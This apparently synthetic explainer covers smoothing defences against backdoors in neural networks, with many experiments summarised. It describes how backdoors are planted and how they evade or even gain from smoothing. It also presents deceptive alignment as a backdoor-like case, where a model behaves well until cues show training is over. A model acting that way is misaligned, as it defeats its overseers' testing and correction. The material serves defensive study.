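# Smoothing neural networks to remove anomalous behaviour on rare inputs

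## Special cases in a trained network and the idea of smoothing them away

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes down what the finished network should do on every possible input, and a network that behaves well on almost all of them may behave quite differently on a few. A *special case* is behaviour on a small set of inputs that differs from what the network's behaviour elsewhere would lead one to expect. *Smoothing* is a family of techniques that are meant to remove special cases while keeping ordinary behaviour, by replacing the network's answer with an average, a vote or a typical value over nearby inputs, weights, training sets or functions.

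### Average accuracy and the single input

Most of the theory treats a trained model as a function f from inputs to answers and measures its performance over a distribution D of pairs (x, y), where y is the correct answer to x. The error rate is L(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y], and the accuracy is 1 − L(f). Both are averages over D, so if an input x* has probability p, changing the answer at x* alone changes the accuracy by at most p. When p is tiny, high accuracy therefore puts almost no constraint on f(x*). *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, also points out that accuracy measures only the average case, not the worst case.

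Testing can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a model is wrong on one input in a million. The probability that it makes no errors on a test of 10,000 independent inputs is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 0.99. A 95% chance of seeing at least one error requires about three million inputs, each with a known correct answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets for language models at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in use. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output means one such output a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

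Language models add a complication because they usually draw their answers at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it picked the most likely word at every step. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The rate of bad behaviour also depends on the distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of one severe behaviour, runaway use of computing resources, in twelve models, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from D, so one who knows a bad input can use it as often as they like.

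### A tax-screening model with a hidden rule

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical example. The US Internal Revenue Service wants a model to screen tax filings for fraud. A human auditor will examine only the filings that the model flags. The agency lacks the expertise to build the model, so it buys one from a company named Eve. The model is 90% accurate on filings drawn at random from the population, but Eve has built in a hidden rule. In one version, the model always passes filings from people on a secret whitelist and tends to send people on a blacklist to audit. In another, every filing has some small secret alteration that makes the model pass it, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only Eve has the key for finding the right alteration, and it sells this service to tax evaders.

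A *trigger* is the input, or the feature added to an input, that sets off a special case. Here it is a whitelisted person's filing or the rewritten address. A *backdoor* is a harmful special case planted deliberately, through the training data or by changing the weights. *Ordinary inputs* come from the distribution the model is meant to serve, where the trigger is absent or extremely rare. If Eve whitelisted 150 of 150 million filers, the whitelist would affect one filing in a million, and a test on 10,000 filings would miss it with the probability calculated above. Even if a whitelisted fraud appeared in the test, it would look like an ordinary error, because a model with 90% accuracy is wrong on one filing in ten.

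Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and by the model's *clean accuracy*, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the two papers that introduced the attack, achieved this by adding images of US traffic signs with a small sticker and a false label to a network's training data. When the sticker was a yellow square, the trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the added images, so a check on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

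The two measures are still in use after the early experiments, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies them to language models. The evidence that defences work has held up less well. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, mostly with simple visible patches as triggers. When they re-ran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance fell substantially.

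An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a trigger can cause errors even in a clean model. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the yellow square cut the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore reports both measures for the backdoored model and for a clean counterpart on the same triggered inputs.

### Special cases that nobody planted

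Ordinary training can unintentionally produce something very like a backdoor, with a trigger that comes from the training data. Earlier work had found that further training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security holes, can make a language model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Mixing in harmless data can hide this misbehaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model further trained on data containing 10% insecure code. The model showed no misbehaviour on the standard evaluation, but it showed some when the prompt resembled the coding examples.

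A more worrying possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system works out what its training rewards and performs well on it, except when there are clues that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor. A robustly aligned model, which keeps behaving well, corresponds to the original model, and a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one. The clue that sets off bad behaviour (the "defection trigger") corresponds to the backdoor trigger. The accompanying paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), describes both cases with two conditions. A backdoored function f* agrees with the original f almost everywhere, so that P[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from a distribution D and some small ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) at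 the trigger x*. For deceptive alignment, D is the distribution of training inputs.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges a flaw in the correspondence. A deceptively aligned model is produced by training, not by an outside attacker, and its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about where it is. This matters for smoothing because the defences that Christiano and colleagues prove to work assume that the trigger is chosen at random before the attacker builds f*. Smoothing then succeeds because f* is unusual among many similar, more normal functions. If training tends to produce deceptive models, a deceptive model need not be unusual, and similar functions may have the same fault.

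### Removing what one has not found

The natural way to deal with a special case is to find it and repair it, but finding it is the hard part. Someone who has not seen the training data is unlikely to guess the cue, and a search through all possible cues may be impractical, as *Conditional misalignment* notes. A skilled attacker can even build backdoors that no efficient test will reveal, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed.

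Or Zamir, a co-author of that work, suggested removing backdoors without first detecting them. Speaking to a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023), Zamir compared this to using hand sanitizer, which people can do without knowing that their hands are dirty. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues credited Zamir and adapted the comparison to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. A defender would likewise put every model through the same procedure without deciding whether it contains a backdoor.

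The comparison with hands depends on two conditions that are harder to meet for networks. The treatment must not harm a clean model, and there is no general reason to expect that it won't. It must also require little data and computation, because a defender with enough trustworthy data could discard the suspect model and train a new one. Showing that further training removes backdoors therefore proves little, since enough further training amounts to retraining, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* remarks.

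### A line with a spike

This toy function, adapted from an example in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015), has the kind of special case that smoothing is meant to remove. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the right answer to x is x. The suspect model f gives the right answer everywhere except within 0.0005 of 0.4, where it adds 0.6. Its graph is therefore a straight line with a narrow spike around 0.4, where f(0.4) = 1, and f is wrong on one input in a thousand.

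Neural networks can take this shape. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) built networks that follow a smooth curve, with narrow spikes that reach noisy data points. They did this by adding tiny, rapid fluctuations to each neuron's activation function. Whether real backdoors look like spikes is an empirical question, though Alam and Saalmann consider sharp local jumps typical of them.

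The defender can smooth over inputs by averaging f over all inputs within 0.05 of 0.4. The spike fills a hundredth of this window, so the average is 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.406. The median is 0.401. Both are close to the right answer, 0.4, and the defender can compute them without knowing that there is a spike. But the window must be much wider than the spike. If Eve had raised the line to 1 over the whole window, the average would be 1.

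Suppose the spike came from one bad example among 1,000. If we train many models, each on a random 100 of the examples, only about one in ten trains on the bad example, and the median answer at 0.4 stays close to 0.4. This requires subsets small enough that most models miss the bad example. Random forests, which Wyner and colleagues studied, also combine many models trained on resampled data, but each sample is as large as the original set and drawn with replacement, so about 63% of the samples include any given example. Their vote therefore still reproduces the bad example and only narrows the spike around it.

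Without considering training, we can average over every function that f might plausibly have been. For example, these could be the plain line and 999 copies of it, each with one spike, at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. Each of these thousand functions agrees with f on at least 99.8% of inputs, so a defender who trusts f only on the whole has little reason to prefer it to the others. At the input 0.4, 999 of the thousand output 0.4. Christiano and colleagues describe averaging over the neighbourhood of a function in this way as "squinting" at it.

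The effect of **smoothing the weights** depends on how the network stores the spike, which the graph of f does not show. Suppose one neuron switches on between two thresholds, 0.3995 and 0.4005, and adds 0.6. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts both thresholds together, the spike covers 0.4 in only about 4% of the noisy copies, so their average answer there is about 0.424. If noise of a few per cent is applied to the 0.6 instead, the spike remains in every copy. The single neuron is a simplification, but Gu and colleagues did find groups of neurons in their traffic-sign networks that were active only when the sticker was present. *Weight smoothing* also covers averaging a network's weights with another network's, and retraining so that small changes to the weights have less effect.

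Smoothing is useful only if it removes the special case and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a model that outputs 0.5 for every input has no spikes and an unmodified model loses no accuracy. Experimenters therefore tend to set a limit on accuracy loss. For example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* stops deleting neurons from a suspect network once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%, because heavier deletion removes the backdoor but leaves the model unusable.

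Computing an attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, so experiments mostly concern backdoors that the experimenters planted themselves. Clean accuracy, like any average over D, barely changes when a model's behaviour changes only on rare inputs. A second spike at 0.7, as narrow as the first, might be correct, a *useful exception* like a rare fact or an irregular verb. Averaging over inputs would flatten it just as thoroughly. If a model needs the exception once in a million inputs, losing it lowers clean accuracy by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

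## Voting over noisy copies of the input

In the example of the line with a spike, the model output a number, so the defender could average its answers over a window. A classifier outputs a label, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", which can't be averaged, so *randomized smoothing* takes a vote instead. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Researchers developed the method against *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that an ordinary model misclassifies them. The method suits a model bought from a stranger because the defender doesn't need the weights or any idea of what the trigger might be.

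To define it exactly, treat an input as a list of d numbers, and so as a point x in d-dimensional space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, with one number between 0 and 1 for the red, the green and the blue of each pixel. If f is the original model, the smoothed model is

g(x) = the label c for which P[f(x + ε) = c] is largest,

where ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers. As Alam and Saalmann point out, g is identical to f when σ is 0. When σ grows without limit, g gives every input the same label, the one that f outputs most often.

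### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an input can move before the vote can change. They measured distance in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the vote, and p is more than half. Then g gives the same label at every point closer to x than

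R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. It equals 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. R is the *certified radius*. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. (With more than two labels the radius can be somewhat larger, because the runner-up may have less than the whole remaining share.)

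The theorem assumes nothing about f, which could be a neural network of any size or a program that Eve wrote by hand. The proof finds the worst f that fits the vote. Suppose f answers "stop sign" on 99% of the noise cloud around x, and the centre of the cloud then moves by some vector δ. The worst f is the one whose stop-sign share is smallest after the move. Its stop-sign region must hold 99% of the original cloud, so it leaves out the points whose probability rises by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, that factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst stop-sign region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

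That reduces the problem to one dimension. The wall is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of length |δ| towards it, the stop-sign share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above half until the centre of the cloud reaches the wall at |δ| = R. The result cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because a model with exactly this wall would produce the same vote at x and a different answer just beyond R.

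The noise is much larger than the radius. With σ = 0.5, it typically moves a 32-by-32 colour image by about 28 (0.5 × √3,072). But the noise spreads this movement over 3,072 directions, so the typical shift in any one direction is only 0.5. An attacker can put the whole change into one direction, so the vote protects against changes of only about the size of σ.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. Their procedure first runs the model on 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how often that label appears and calculates a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Reusing the first copies would give too high an estimate for a label that won partly by luck. The procedure returns the label and the radius if the lower bound is above one half, and otherwise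 abstains.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the true share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer is p, then n copies all receive it with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.001 with n = 100,000 gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of 3.8σ, or about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. A million unanimous copies would raise this only to about 2.2, although the true radius of a model that always gives the same answer is infinite.

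Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. Voting over 100 noisy copies without certifying the result took 0.15 seconds, but the vote abstained on 12% of the images. Hardware has improved since then, but *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, still lists the thousands of runs per image and the small chance of a false certificate as smoothing's two basic limits.

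A large radius also requires a model that classifies noisy images accurately, which ordinary image classifiers don't do. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, but a defender with little data cannot easily retrain a model someone else supplied. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining by placing a denoising network in front of the unchanged classifier. The theorem applies to the two networks together. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a better denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) and certified 71% of ImageNet images as correct at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

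Someone who can tamper with the training data can shrink the certified radius. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to training images and left the labels correct. Models trained on these images lost more than 30% of the average certified radius for one chosen class, even when the training used noise, though the smaller certificates were still true. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combined noise in training with noise at the input to produce a single certificate that covers changes to both the training data and the input.

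### How far a patch moves an image

The most common trigger in backdoor experiments is a small, bright patch. A 3-by-3 white patch on a black part of a colour image changes 27 numbers from 0 to 1, so it moves the image by √27, or about 5.2. At σ = 0.5, this is more than four times the radius for a 99% vote and well beyond the 1.9 that a unanimous vote can certify. If the worst-case decision boundary lay in the direction of the patch, the correct label's share would fall from 99% to almost zero.

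To certify a distance of 5.2 with 100,000 unanimous copies, the defender needs noise with σ = 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues tested noise up to σ = 1 on ImageNet. At that level, their smoothed model classified 44% of the images correctly, and they could certify only 12% as correct at radius 3.

Higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues observed, but they do not solve the problem. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the defender can use about four times the σ. However, a sticker that covers the same part of the scene also covers 16 times as many pixels, so it moves the image four times as far.

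A faint trigger can move an image much less in this sense than a small patch does. Changing every number in a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.02 moves it by only 1.1, which is within the radius of a 99% vote at σ = 0.5. The theorem can therefore guarantee that a faint pattern won't change the outcome of the vote, but give no such guarantee for a visible white square.

Some triggers are far larger than the 3-by-3 patch. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) used a grid of 30 black or white squares, each 8 pixels wide, which covered 3.8% of the image. On a mid-grey background, this grid moves the image by about 38. They concluded that defences against adversarial examples do not work on backdoors like theirs, because the triggers are not small perturbations. But they did not test this, since the four defences in their experiments were all methods of repairing the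 network and did not include smoothing.

A trigger outside the certified radius may still fail to change the vote. The theorem has to hold for every possible f, even the worst case, and a real network might stop responding to a patch once the patch is noisy. Whether it does depends on how sharply the network's behaviour changes around the trigger, which has to be measured by experiment.

### A guarantee for a model that nobody trusts

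Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who proved in 2022 that backdoors can be undetectable, also proposed smoothing as a way to use models that might contain them. The defender takes a suspect model h, whose output is between −1 and 1, and replaces h(x) with its average over Gaussian noise, h̃(x) = E[h(x + ε)]. Their Theorem 7.1 covers both the robustness and the accuracy of h̃.

The robustness half applies to any two inputs x and y:

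|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × (the distance between x and y).

The bound holds for every h, even one designed maliciously. Both h̃(x) and h̃(y) are averages of h, weighted by bell curves centred at x and y respectively. Since h never exceeds 1 in size, the two averages cannot differ by more than the area between the curves, which shrinks to zero as x and y come together. The constant e√2, about 3.8, is larger than necessary, since calculating the area exactly gives about 0.8.

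The accuracy half guarantees that the average error of h̃ is at most that of h plus 2Lσ√d. It requires assumptions about the task, but not about the model. The true function f* must be smooth, changing by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs must be spread evenly over some region. A noisy copy lies on average at most σ√d from the original, so the right answer there differs by at most Lσ√d on average. The factor 2 allows for noisy copies that fall outside the region.

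This bound is weak for images. If every number in an image lies between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so f* varies by at most L√d over all possible images. A model that always output the midpoint of that range would have an error of at most L√d/2. At σ = 0.25, the theorem's bound on the error added by smoothing is also L√d/2. The accuracy half of the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at the noise levels in the experiments described here, which mostly start at 0.25.

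In practice, smoothed models do much better than the bound, and the defender does not have to rely on it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the robustness half holds regardless, so the defender can safely smooth first and then measure accuracy on trusted examples. If accuracy is too low, the defender has wasted only the effort.

### Choosing the amount of noise

Adding more noise makes it possible to certify the model against larger changes to the input, but it also makes the model less accurate. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on the 32-by-32 colour images of CIFAR-10, using a denoiser and classifier of the kind Carlini and colleagues introduced. The table gives the percentage of test images that the smoothed model classified correctly with at least the stated certified radius, based on 10,000 noisy copies per image.

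| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 3.2σ. No single σ is best at every radius, so Sun and colleagues chose σ separately for each image. They proved that the certificate remains valid if the chosen σ is the same everywhere within the certified radius, and they used a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that it is constant there. After further training of the classifier, this gave 70.5% at radius 0 and 45.3% at radius 0.5, but only 3.1% at radius 2.5. None of these models can certify a prediction against a patch that moves the image by 5.2.

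Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues explain that a defender who knows the size of a backdoor's trigger can set σ above it, but an attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. They warn that the attacker may even be able to hide a backdoor that takes so much noise to neutralise that the model becomes useless on clean inputs.

One of their own constructions behaves this way. It is a network with a single hidden layer, in which each neuron computes the cosine of a random combination of the inputs. The attacker rigs the random choices so that adding a secret vector k to any input reverses the sign of every neuron, which flips the answer. The answers for noisy copies flip too, except for copies that lie almost exactly on the boundary between the answers. If 90% of the noisy copies of x produce a yes, about 90% of the noisy copies of x + k produce a no, so the backdoor works on the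 smoothed model as well as on the original.

The radius theorem implies that adding more noise can overcome this backdoor only by bringing every vote close to a tie. Since x and x + k get opposite answers, with equal majorities, their certified regions cannot overlap, and neither radius can be more than half the length of k. The majority at x can therefore be at most Φ(0.5), or 69%, if σ equals the length of k, and at most 54% if σ is five times that length.

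### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

So far the attacker has had to make the trigger larger than the certified radius. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024. Smoothing gives the right answer at an input x* only if f is right on most of the points around x*, and someone who builds the model can make f wrong on all of them. The vote at x* is then wrong, and the model's average accuracy does not noticeably fall.

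In the tax example, Eve had whitelisted 150 of 150 million filers. To defeat smoothing, Eve extends the rule to every filing that resembles a whitelisted one. Suppose this covers 100 other filings for each person on the list. The rule then affects 15,000 more filings, or one in 10,000, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for the agency to notice.

With images, the attack can have even fewer side effects. Cohen and colleagues observed that when σ is moderately large, images with added noise hardly overlap with natural images. An attacker can therefore change the model's answers on noisy copies of x* while leaving its answers on almost all clean images unchanged.

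The same approach works when the attacker wants a trigger that works on many inputs instead of a fixed list. Eve would choose an alteration large enough to move a filing outside the certified region around the original, and make the model pass everything near the altered filing. Honest filings are almost never in that area, so this also reduces accuracy very little.

The objection is consistent with both theorems. If f passes 99% of the noisy copies of a fraudulent filing, and σ is 0.5, then the smoothed model provably passes every filing within 1.16 of it, so the defender has a valid certificate for Eve's answer. The robustness half of Theorem 7.1 does not prevent this either, because a function can be smooth and still be wrong throughout a neighbourhood.

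The attack is easy because smoothing queries the model only near x*, and the attacker knows this. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead proposed querying the model at random points distributed like ordinary inputs. An attacker cannot corrupt the model's answers at most of these points without ruining its accuracy, but the method works only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure.

### Stable answers and right answers

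A certificate guarantees that no change to the input smaller than R will alter the smoothed model's answer. It does not guarantee that the answer is right, which depends on how the model votes around the input. If the smoothed model is right on the clean input and the trigger is smaller than the radius certified there, the triggered input must also get the right answer. In use, however, the defender sees only the input that arrives, which may already contain a trigger. A certificate at that input guarantees that the clean original would get the same answer if it lies within R, but does not show whether it does.

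Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this gap in models without a backdoor. They looked for image changes that are large in distance but hard to see, such as smooth shifts in brightness, and adjusted them until most noisy copies of the image got the same wrong label. In one case the smoothed model labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius. The less restricted of the attack's two versions produced a certified wrong label for every image on which the smoothed model did not abstain.

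On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for natural ones, so the wrong answers looked safer than the ordinary ones. But on ImageNet with the same σ, the altered images had the smaller average radius, 0.38 against 0.61. On both datasets, the size of the radius was no guide to whether the label was correct. Ghiasi and colleagues stressed that the certificates were still technically true, because the changes to the images were larger than the radius.

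*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point, that a certificate cannot show whether an input has been altered, and adds that certificates can help an attacker. No change smaller than the certified radius can alter the answer, so an attacker who sees the radius can skip those changes. An attack that uses this found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

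## Whether behaviour changes sharply around a trigger

Smoothing over inputs flattens the spike in the toy line because most nearby inputs lie outside the spike, but smoothing fails if an attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood. Whether it works on an ordinary backdoor, planted through the training data, depends on which of these cases the backdoor resembles.

### Three meanings of "sharp"

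The spike at 0.4 is sharp in three ways. The trigger is *small*, since moving the input by less than 0.001 can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It is *fragile*, since a little noise restores the right answer, and *exact*, since no input elsewhere causes the same error. A trigger in a neural network can have some of these properties without the others.

Even a small trigger can withstand random noise. Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), studied four backdoored image classifiers. One had a single-pixel trigger, which moved an image by 1.04 on average, and another had a nine-pixel pattern, which moved it by 3.08. The other two triggers were a square patch and a polygon, which moved images by 25 and 48. Suppose a flat boundary between the two answers lies halfway along the single-pixel move, 0.52 from the triggered image. Only the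 part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so at σ = 0.25 the boundary is 2.08 standard deviations away and about 2% of the noisy copies cross it.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, rely on the same fact. They assume that most small changes to a clean image leave its label unchanged, and that the same holds for a nearby triggered image. They note that this would be impossible in a low-dimensional space but is not unusual in a high-dimensional one.

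### Noise around a triggered input

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, measured how fragile backdoors are. They added Gaussian noise to an image 250 times, recorded the share pₖ of the copies that received each label k, and calculated the entropy

W = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

W is 0 if every copy gets the same label, and largest if all labels are equally common. The networks classified images from either CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Each trigger was a small pattern in the lower right corner. In one version of the attack, 15% of the training images carried the trigger and a single false label. In another, each triggered image was labelled as the next class in the list. A third version used only about 250 triggered images among more than 50,000.

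Grosse and colleagues found that a network's output was smoother around triggered images than around clean ones. Noise often changed the label of a clean image but rarely, if ever, changed the attacker's label on a triggered one. A pattern absent from the training data did not have this effect. The output also tended to be smoother around triggers that worked more reliably. The correlation between average W, which is lower for smoother output, and attack success rate was −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 across 79 on Fashion-MNIST.

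To avoid overfitting, Grosse and colleagues undertrained the CIFAR-10 networks, which reached only about 60% clean accuracy. These networks are probably unsure about many clean images, which would exaggerate the contrast. But the Fashion-MNIST networks were about 90% accurate and showed the same pattern.

These results are a problem for a defender who relies on voting. If all 250 noisy copies of a triggered image get the attacker's label, the defender can certify that label, with 99.9% confidence, out to a radius of about 1.9σ.

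A backdoor tolerates noise because of how the attacker plants it. The attacker puts the same patch on pictures of shirts, shoes and bags, and labels them all as trousers. The patch is the only thing these pictures reliably share, so the network can fit them by responding to the patch alone. Such a network still labels a picture as trousers when noise is added outside the patch, just as it does when the patch appears on a different item.

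Noise also falls on the patch itself, but a neuron can still detect a patch of several pixels through a lot of noise. Suppose a neuron adds up the 27 numbers in a 3-by-3 colour patch. A white patch on a black background raises the sum by 27, while noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes it by only 2.6 (0.5 × √27). If the neuron switches on at 13.5, it will almost never miss the patch. For the best detector of this kind, the signal-to-noise ratio is the distance the trigger moves the image, divided by σ. To hide the patch from this detector, the defender needs a σ about as large as that distance, which for a bright patch is enough noise to ruin accuracy on clean images.

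*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already used this stability to detect triggered images. It blends the incoming image with 100 other images, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the network's output over the blends. When a handwritten 8 was blended with other digits, the predicted digit varied. When the 8 had a small square in the corner, the prediction was always 7, the attacker's target. A low average entropy therefore suggests a trigger, and STRIP flags images that fall below a threshold, which the defender can set using clean images alone. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered digits with the square. It missed none in four other tests, which used a heart-shaped trigger on digits, two triggers on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs.

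STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues trained a network with a trigger meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. A network with this backdoor has to recognise the object as well as the trigger, so blending in another picture, as STRIP does, can stop the backdoor from working. Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender without examples of triggered images would probably miss the backdoor.

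A stable answer does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on both clean and backdoored networks. This program looks for a small pattern that makes a network give every image the same label. It found patterns that no one had trained into the networks, and the smoothness test flagged all of them as backdoors.

### Recovering a trigger from a smoothed classifier

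Sun and Kolter found that a backdoor's trigger is easier to find using a smoothed classifier than the original, which suggests that smoothing does not remove the backdoor. Their method, SmoothInv, needs only one clean image and a candidate target label. It averages the classifier's output over 40 noisy copies of the image, then changes the image step by step to raise the averaged probability of the target label. The total change is limited to a fixed distance of either 5 or 10.

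The same search on an ordinary network tends to find faint, noise-like changes that exploit accidental weaknesses. Averaging over noise weakens these changes and leaves patterns that still work when noisy, such as the trigger. For the two networks with tiny triggers in the upper left corner, SmoothInv produced patterns in that corner. When Sun and Kolter added these patterns to other images, both networks gave the attacker's label 99.5% of the time, compared with 84% and 85% for patterns found without smoothing. For the polygon trigger, the figures were 88% with smoothing and 36% without.

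Sun and Kolter also tried to defeat their own method by training networks to give the right label whenever a triggered image was noisy. The table gives attack success rates (%) for the original triggers before and after smoothing with σ = 0.25.

| Trigger | Training | Original network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pixels | Ordinary backdoor | 99.3 | 94.9 |
| Nine pixels | Taught to fail under noise | 92.6 | 59.6 |
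| One pixel | Ordinary backdoor | 79.7 | 59.2 |
| One pixel | Taught to fail under noise | 45.8 | 31.4 |

Smoothing hardly affected the ordinary nine-pixel backdoor, and the single-pixel one still worked about three quarters as often as before. The extra training made both backdoors more fragile under noise, but also less reliable without it. It did not hide the nine-pixel backdoor from SmoothInv, which still found patterns that worked 89% of the time. This leaves an attacker with a dilemma, because a defender can use noise to find the trigger if the backdoor survives noise, and can remove the backdoor by smoothing if it doesn't.

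A denoiser in front of the classifier can disable a trigger that survives plain smoothing. Sun and Kolter planted a trigger consisting of a 10-by-10 patch of random noise, and it worked on every image. It remained highly effective under plain smoothing, even though clean accuracy fell sharply. With a denoiser, its success rate dropped to zero at σ = 0.12, presumably because the denoiser removed the trigger along with the added noise. The nine-pixel trigger, which does not resemble noise, survived moderate noise with or without a denoiser.

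### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A backdoor that tolerates noise must respond to many inputs besides the attacker's trigger. Abad and colleagues looked for inputs that have the same effect inside the network but look nothing like the original trigger. They averaged the activations in a late layer over clean images and over triggered images, and took the difference as the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. They then moved the activations of 100 clean images in this direction. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance the trigger usually moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. It was still nearly 100% at 1.5 times that distance, so the region of activations that produces the attacker's label extends well beyond the point the trigger reaches.

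Next they altered the images, changing each pixel value by at most an eighth of its range, to push the activations in this direction and raise the score of the attacker's label. On a CIFAR-10 network with a white patch as the trigger, this produced the attacker's label for 99.8% of images, compared with 97.3% for the patch. It often worked even after the network had been repaired. Neural Attention Distillation, one repair method, retrains the suspect network to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. It cut the patch's success rate to 8.9%, about what chance would give with ten classes, but images altered this way still succeeded 63.4% of the time. After a different repair, called BAN, the patch succeeded 11.7% of the time and the altered images 80.9%.

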